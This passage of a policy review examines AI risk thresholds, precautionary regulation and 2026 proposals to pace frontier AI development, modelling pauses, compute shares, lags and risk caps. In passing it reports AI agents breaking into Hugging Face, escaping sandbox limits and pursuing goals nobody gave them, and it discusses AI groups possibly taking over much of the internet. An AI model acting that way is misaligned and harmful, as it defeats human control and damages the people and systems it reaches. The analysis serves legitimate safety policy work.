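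The proposed rule would require a developer to add safeguards once its model completed the whole simulated attack at least occasionally, with a fixed amount of computing. The rule isn't based on the dollar figures. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten trials and Mythos Preview in six. OpenAI applied its "High" threshold and added safeguards, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold at the time. A common rule would have covered both models.

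The paper requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, to stop one lucky trial from triggering the rule. But with its statistical method, a single success always meets that condition. A model with a true success rate of 1% would have about a 10% chance of triggering the rule in ten trials. Regulators who want to avoid this should require a minimum success rate.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues find too little evidence to propose a numerical threshold. For AI that speeds up AI research, they measure the rate of progress instead of harm, and would require action when a company's models improve at five times the past rate for at least three months. Mythos Preview represented progress at about 2.7 times the past rate. Anthropic's threshold is twice the normal rate for a year. If the past rate and the normal rate are the same, both thresholds allow one extra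 year's worth of progress.

### Prohibition, monitored trial or approval

A regulator can block a safe technology or allow a harmful one. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, uses signal detection theory, a method for making decisions from noisy evidence, to weigh these mistakes against each other. Suppose a test produces a result that would be R times as likely if the technology were harmful as if it were safe. The regulator should block the technology when

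R > (probability it is safe × cost of wrongly blocking it) ÷ (probability it is harmful × cost of wrongly allowing it).

Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of being harmful, and wrongly allowing it would cause 20 times as much loss as wrongly blocking it, with each loss measured relative to the correct decision. The regulator should then block it if the test result is more than 0.45 times as likely for a harmful technology as for a safe one. This includes results that slightly favor safety.

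When the right-hand side is extremely small, almost any result would lead the regulator to block the technology, so the regulator has no reason to wait for one. Kaivanto calls this a red light. When the right-hand side is extremely large, almost any result would lead to approval, which is a green light. In between is an amber light, where the evidence could change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor.

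How lopsided the expected costs must be depends on the quality of the evidence. The next table applies Kaivanto's formulas and shows a red light when the chance that the evidence would clear a safe technology is below about 0.4%.

| Chance that the test gives a harmful technology a worse score than a safe one | Red light if wrongly allowing has an expected cost more than |
|---|---|
| 64% | 4 times that of wrongly blocking |
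| 76% | 23 times |
| 92% | 1,500 times |

The green-light limits are the same, but with the two mistakes swapped. Better tests make the amber range much wider, because there is more to gain from seeing their results.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a system would certainly cause extinction if released now but would be safe after six more months of work. Wrongly allowing it has an expected cost of $34 trillion, and wrongly holding it back costs about $9 trillion. The ratio is less than 4, so the system gets an amber light on all three tests in the table. If the chance is 10%, the ratio is about 42, and the system gets a red light on the first two tests and an amber light on the best one.

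For the amber range, Kaivanto recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a product under supervision, usually for about six months and on a limited scale. The limits reduce the harm a mistake can do while the regulator learns. The UK's medicines regulator opened a sandbox for AI medical devices in 2024. Kaivanto doubts that sandboxes suit general-purpose models, because nobody can list all the ways people might use them and the harm each mistake would do. Some systems may also escape the limits, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

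People who favor precaution and people who favor innovation can both use this model, as long as they accept that each kind of mistake has a finite cost. But Kaivanto expects interest groups to dispute those costs. If people also distrust the evidence, the amber range disappears for them. Anyone who thinks wrongly allowing the technology has even a slightly higher expected cost than wrongly restricting it will want a ban, and anyone who thinks the opposite will want no restrictions.

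### Putting a price on lives at risk

*Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?* (Herzog, 2024) uses the value of a statistical life to decide how strictly to regulate AI. At $9 million per life, the world's 8 billion people are worth $72,000 trillion. A 0.001% risk of losing them all has an expected cost of $720 billion, and Herzog recommends safety measures if they would cost less than that worldwide.

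A simulation estimates the risk from ordinary uses of AI at 0.002% to 0.006% by 2100, which gives an expected cost of $1.44 trillion to $4.32 trillion. Herzog concludes that governments should prohibit uses that threaten humanity's existence and regulate other uses lightly or not at all, because the benefits of AI probably exceed this expected cost.

The simulated probabilities cannot support that conclusion. Herzog derives them from past and projected growth in US productivity, assuming a mathematical link between economic stability, the intensity of AI use and risk. The calculation uses no evidence about harm from AI. Using the 5% median from the survey by Grace and colleagues instead would give $3,600 trillion, although the 5% figure covers more extreme outcomes. Herzog also repeats Posner's mistake of comparing the cost of a measure with the whole expected loss.

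The all-or-nothing advice about existential risks comes from another assumption in Herzog's theory, that each extra unit of protection reduces risk by the same amount. Under this assumption, if the first unit is worth adding, so is every other unit up to the maximum. If the first measures are instead the most effective, as in Jones's spending model, the best level of protection can lie between none and the maximum, so it can be best to restrict a dangerous use without banning it.

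Adding up costs in dollars also hides who bears them. The stricter toxicity filter costs legitimate users $20 million a year, and its net gain is $170 million however that loss is distributed. The loss could be $200 on each of 100,000 requests from researchers around the world, or $1 million for each of 20 small laboratories, which might put them out of business.

The same problem arises when lives are given a dollar value. Herzog uses $9 million per life for everyone, but cites values as low as $1 million for poorer countries. If the value varied by country, a death in a poor country could count for a ninth as much as one in a rich country, although people there may have had no say in building or releasing the system. Some safety regulators deal with this by limiting the risk to each person as well as the total. US oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits near schools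 and hospitals. An AI regulator could likewise cap the risk or financial loss that a restriction leaves any one group to bear, as well as requiring the restriction to pass a cost-benefit test.

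## Designing limits on the pace of frontier development

Thresholds apply to single models, so every model a company releases can pass its tests while the industry as a whole advances faster than anyone learns to control its systems. In 2026, several groups therefore proposed limiting the speed of frontier development itself, which they call pacing. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research (the use of AI to build better AI) through international coordination. That count comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank.

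### The 2026 proposals

The AI Futures Project responded to the letter in August with four options for the US government.

- **A pause.** Companies stop improving their most capable models and use all their computing power to serve outside customers.
- **Minimum shares.** Companies reserve fixed shares of their computing power for customers and for published safety research, such as 70% and 25%.
- **A lag.** Companies may use AI in AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
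- **A risk cap.** Outside assessors estimate each company's risk, and the government limits it to, for example, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month.

The AI Futures Project would start with the simplest option, either minimum shares or the lag, and move to harder ones as the government gains experience. It considers the risk cap the best rule in principle but the hardest to run well. It is confident that aggressive pacing should start by the time AI fully automates coding. Its members' median forecasts for that date range from 2027 to 2030.

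A monthly cap on risk allows more total risk than it may seem to. If three companies each run a hazard of 1% a month for 18 months, the hazard adds up to 0.54, a 42% probability of catastrophe. If the cap slows development to 30 months, the probability can reach 59%.

How much time a slowdown could gain depends on China. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at four to eight months, but estimates that Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up if US development halted, because they learn a lot from American models. The United States could therefore gain about a year by acting alone, and years or even decades through an international agreement.

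In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argues for slowing down. AI has sped up its own development since about that summer, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed how a large group of AI systems can pursue a goal nobody gave them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger because researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about these risks.

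Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

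The first essay did not specify how much slower development should be. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law that includes a speed limit on AI that improves AI, but rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Anthropic will wait 14 days voluntarily and delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

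This is a much shorter version of the AI Futures Project's nine-month lag. Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If six more generations of models would bring AI to a critical level, as Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, waiting 14 days for each would add at most 84 days. The proposed law would add at most 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time Amodei wants. The true delays would be shorter, because researchers could keep using older models while they waited.

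Other critics doubt that AI companies should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favorably to the September essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that a federal law should let states go further and keep companies liable for harm. But he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, so he doubts that encouraging rivals to match them justifies taking part in the race. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, see evidence of rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much full automation would speed up capabilities.

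The US government has so far relied on voluntary measures. In August, it announced that it had finished a framework for evaluating advanced models but would not reveal its contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes September's one-page White House accord as having "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. The accord mentions future laws only vaguely, and Amodei called it "a start". The White House has also taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but neither the accord nor the hotline limits the speed of development.

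### Promising a risk cap and a deadline

A regulator who limited the pace of frontier development would want to promise that risk will stay below a cap and that the delay will not let a rival take the lead. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines whether a regulator can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research is.

The model covers the period from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over this period. A developer divides its growing computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, and the hazard per month is

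[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the state hazard per month at capability F, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which protects every later model as well as the current one. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

Slower development adds state hazard without removing any steps, so it reduces the total risk only if researchers learn enough in the extra time. During a pause, the step hazard stops but the state hazard continues.

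Gan again uses the AI Futures Project's example, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and the risk is 75%, or 40% with regulation. To estimate the productivity of safety research from these figures, Gan assumes that the regulation works like a 12-month pause at the start. A month of safety research at the usual 5% share of computing power then has to remove 8.3% of all later hazard, which is the fitted productivity.

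The scenario caps the hazard at 4.9% a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. It also allows no level of capability to arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could take the lead at any level.

### The minimum learning time

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. If that hazard continued, a catastrophe would occur after 11 days on average. The hazard has to fall by a factor of 57 to get below the cap, which requires a knowledge stock of ln 57, or about 4.05.

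Even if the developer puts all its computing power into safety research, it learns only 2.74 times as fast as with the usual 5%. Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power, and that the other half has diminishing returns. At the fitted productivity, the stock can therefore grow by at most 0.236 a month, so

minimum learning time = 4.05 ÷ 0.236 = 17.2 months.

The regulator has 30 months, 18 for development at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay. If the productivity of safety research is only half its fitted value, learning takes at least 34 months, and no rule can allow enough time for it without exceeding the permitted delay. This conflict arises whenever productivity falls below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value.

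If a regulator can't rule out that productivity is only half the fitted value, then by the same formula it has to either extend the deadline to allow at least 16.4 months of delay or raise the cap from 0.049 to at least 0.082 a month. Even these changes might not be enough, because the minimum learning time assumes that the developer does only safety research.

### Learning first, then developing

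Gan also constructs a plan that still allows development. For the first 12 months, the developer uses all its computing power for safety research. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then follow the original 18-month schedule with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%. The other 87.5% goes to safety research until development finishes in month 30.

At full speed, the hazard from the final step equals the final model's state hazard, so this plan needs a 114-fold reduction instead of a 57-fold one. Under this plan, both promises hold if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69 of that value, the model doesn't determine whether any plan works.

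With productivity at 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed benchmark. This comparison understates the improvement because the benchmark uses the fitted productivity. If safety research were half as productive, for instance, the risk at full speed would be 93.5%.

| Plan | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Services lost over two years | Over five years | Risk at fitted productivity |
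|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the cap | None | None | 75% |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 0.69 | 100% | 13% | 2% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then divide the spare computing power | 1.00 | 52% | 4.1% | 8% |
| Learn for 12 months, then return to the usual 5% for safety | 1.08 | 51% | 4.7% | 9% |

The 13% loss looks modest only because computing power doubles every six months, so most of the five-year total comes near the end. Customers receive nothing for the first 30 months. Few governments would accept that, and few companies could survive it without other income.

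Better evidence about safety research would greatly reduce the loss from keeping the promises. If the regulator could establish that productivity is at least the fitted value, the 7.5-month plan would be enough, and the five-year loss would fall from 13% to 4.1%. But that plan has no margin for error, and it leaves a risk of 8% at the fitted productivity instead of 2%.

All of these plans rely on early lessons remaining useful. If half of what researchers learn about weak models stops applying to the strongest ones, the plan to learn for 12 months and then use all the spare computing power for safety would require 1.07 times the productivity Gan estimates, so it would fail even if that estimate were exactly right.

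### When to pause

Amodei and the AI Futures Project expect safety research to achieve more as AI improves. Bostrom's timing model favors a late pause for a similar reason. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause in which the developer moves its capability research budget to safety.

| Productivity at the end of the period | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
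|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Even a threefold rise in research productivity does not justify waiting if early knowledge keeps its value, because knowledge gained early also reduces risk in the months in between. Waiting helps noticeably only when research becomes more productive and early lessons go out of date, and even then the gain is only about three percentage points.

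Waiting too long to pause is a much larger mistake. In the main scenario, even a short pause raises the total risk if it starts after about month 16.7. By then the existing model is very dangerous to keep in use, and little development remains that could benefit from new knowledge. A cap can also rule out pause dates that look attractive on average, because a late pause can't undo an earlier breach.

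### Who should give up the computing power

A regulator could ask for much less than 30 months without service. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan limits the customers' loss to 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The computing power for the extra safety research can come from customer services or from capability research.

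Taking computing power from capability research slows development, whereas taking it from customers leaves new capabilities on schedule. Slower development gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each capability level is reached, but it also prolongs the state hazard at each level. Customers also wait longer for better models and for the computing power that will become available when capability research ends.

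The better source of computing power for safety research therefore depends on how much of the released computing power customers could use. Customers have 45% of the total at full speed. If they could use everything that capability research releases, their share would rise to 95%. Delay would then lose a lot of value, so the computing power for safety research should come from customers. If they could use none of it, their share would stay at 45%, and capability research should contribute too. Capability research should contribute only if the customers' share would end up below 63.5%.

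The evidence is mixed on how easily a developer can move computing power between uses. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", but Anthropic also warns in that filing that it may end up with infrastructure that doesn't suit its needs.

The answer also depends on how much the developer already spends on research. When the research share is above 64%, drawing on capability research sacrifices less, even if customers could use everything it releases. According to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. A larger safety program also strengthens the case for drawing on capability research. If customers may lose 34.5% of their services instead of 11.5%, the switching point rises to 106.5%, which is more than customers could ever have.

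With the smaller budget, taking the computing power from customers lowers a 75% risk at full speed to 51%, and a 25% risk to 14%. The developer should do more of the safety research early, when its findings can make more of the remaining development safer and customers lose less because models are weaker. The resulting risk is within one percentage point of that under the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research. A regulator with a small budget therefore gains little by also slowing capability research, but most of the risk remains.

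### What survives a lower starting risk

Both papers rely on illustrative numbers from one group, the AI Futures Project. The next table shows how the results change if the risk at full speed is lower. Gan reports the first row and the fall from 25% to 14%, and the other figures follow from the papers' formulas. The last two columns keep the cap at 0.049 a month.

| Risk at full speed | Risk after learning first, at 0.69 productivity | Risk when customers fund safety | No rule works below this productivity | Learning first works from |
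|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8% | 51% | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 25% | 1.7% | 14% | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.6% | 5% | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 5% | 0.3% | 3% | 0.11 | 0.21 |

Gan instead lowers the cap in proportion to the starting risk, so the required reduction is always 57-fold and the limits stay at 0.57 and 0.69. The best time to pause and the 63.5% switching point don't depend on the starting risk either. If development is slower, taking 36 months at full speed, the limits fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but learning first means customers lose 43% of five-year services.

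Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the starting risk. At the prices in the six-month example, a 12-month delay costs about $18 trillion and breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by 0.53 percentage points. Learning first cuts that risk by 67 points if it starts at 75%, and by 4.7 points if it starts at 5%. If it starts at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, even eliminating it would not justify the delay. This comparison treats an AI takeover as extinction and ignores the services customers lose while they wait, so the break-even point is probably higher.

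A lower starting risk doesn't confirm the fitted productivity, which combines the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation would cut the risk to 40% with Gan's assumption that the regulation resembles a pause. Neither is a measurement, so a regulator can't yet tell whether actual productivity is above or below 0.57 times the fitted value.

### Pauses, shares, caps and taxes

If safety research turns out to be less productive than expected, a pause of fixed length still ends on time but leaves more risk, whereas a risk cap holds the monthly hazard down but takes longer. Gan's cap delays development by 12 months at the fitted estimate of safety research productivity, 25 months at half that estimate and 52 months at a quarter.

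| Rule | What it fixes | What it leaves uncertain | What enforcers must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | How long development stops | Risk, and the speed afterward | That no computing power trains or improves models |
| Minimum shares | How companies divide their computing power | Risk | How companies use it, and whether they publish the safety research |
| Lag | The age of the models used in AI research | Risk | Which model does which work |
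| Risk cap | The monthly hazard | Delay | The hazard itself, which assessors can only estimate |
| Tax on capability research | The price of going faster | Both speed and risk | How much computing power goes to the taxed research |

The AI Futures Project prefers the risk cap because it slows development most when AI is most dangerous, and rewards companies for using safer methods. Gan's simulations are less favorable to the cap. In the next table, each rule delays development by at most 12 months, except the one in the last row, which causes no delay. Gan adjusts the underlying danger so that full speed always carries a 75% risk.

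| Risk of catastrophe | Fitted productivity | A quarter of fitted productivity | Productivity triples by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares | 16.4% | 59.7% | 11.8% |
| Pause, with safety research | 20.2% | 54.2% | 19.7% |
| Pause, only serving customers | 62.7% | 68.6% | 61.6% |
| Risk cap | 64.5% | 99.5% | 10.0% |
| Lag | 68.2% | 87.1% | 56.1% |
| More safety research, funded by customers | 45.9% | 67.6% | 39.1% |

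The cap does badly in the first two columns because the simulated company slows down only when it reaches the cap, then spends many extra months with a very capable model while the hazard stays just under the limit. Under the learn-first plan, the company meets the same cap with a risk of only 2% at the fitted productivity, so a regulator who adopts a cap should also require companies to prepare early.

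When safety research becomes much more productive as AI improves, the cap is slightly better than minimum shares. The disagreement between Gan's simulations and the AI Futures Project therefore depends largely on how much more researchers will achieve with stronger AI.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can raise the risk. Minimum shares raise it by 5.4 percentage points, and the lag raises it by 16.8. A 12-month pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points, because the developer returns with more computing power and passes through the dangerous levels faster. This benefit depends on the assumption that faster steps are no more dangerous than slow ones, and critics of pauses worry about this faster progress after a pause.

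Rules about computing power are easier to enforce than rules about risk, because auditors can check whether a company is serving customers or training a model more easily than they can judge its chance of causing a catastrophe. They would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the AI Futures Project would require companies to publish their safety work. A company that used the computing power set aside for safety to improve its models would then be helping its competitors. A pause also has loopholes, since companies could stockpile training data for later and keep making existing models cheaper to run.

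Risk assessments are easier to manipulate than a minimum share that is the same for every company. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked.

Taxes set no fixed limit on speed and let each company decide how much a faster schedule is worth. But Gan reports that Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found in 2023 that taxes fall short when developers disagree about risk. To see one way this can happen, suppose that finishing a month sooner would earn each of two companies $10 billion, and that each would lose $2 trillion in a catastrophe. The cautious company thinks the faster schedule adds 0.3 percentage points of risk, an expected loss of $6 billion. The optimistic one thinks it adds 0.01 points, an expected loss of $0.2 billion.

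A $5 billion tax on the faster schedule would stop the cautious company from racing, but not the optimistic one. Stopping both would take a tax of more than $9.8 billion, over twice what it would take to stop the cautious company alone. If optimists also take fewer precautions, the lower tax would give the lead to the more dangerous developer. A minimum share or a cap would bind both companies whatever they believed.

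The regulator can start with a small version of one of these rules and revise it over time, as with Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limits. The AI Futures Project suggests piloting a minimum safety share of 5% to 20% now, mainly to work out what companies should have to publish. If the pilot also tracked how well the resulting safety methods worked on each new generation of models, it could provide the first evidence on how productive safety research is and how long its findings stay useful.
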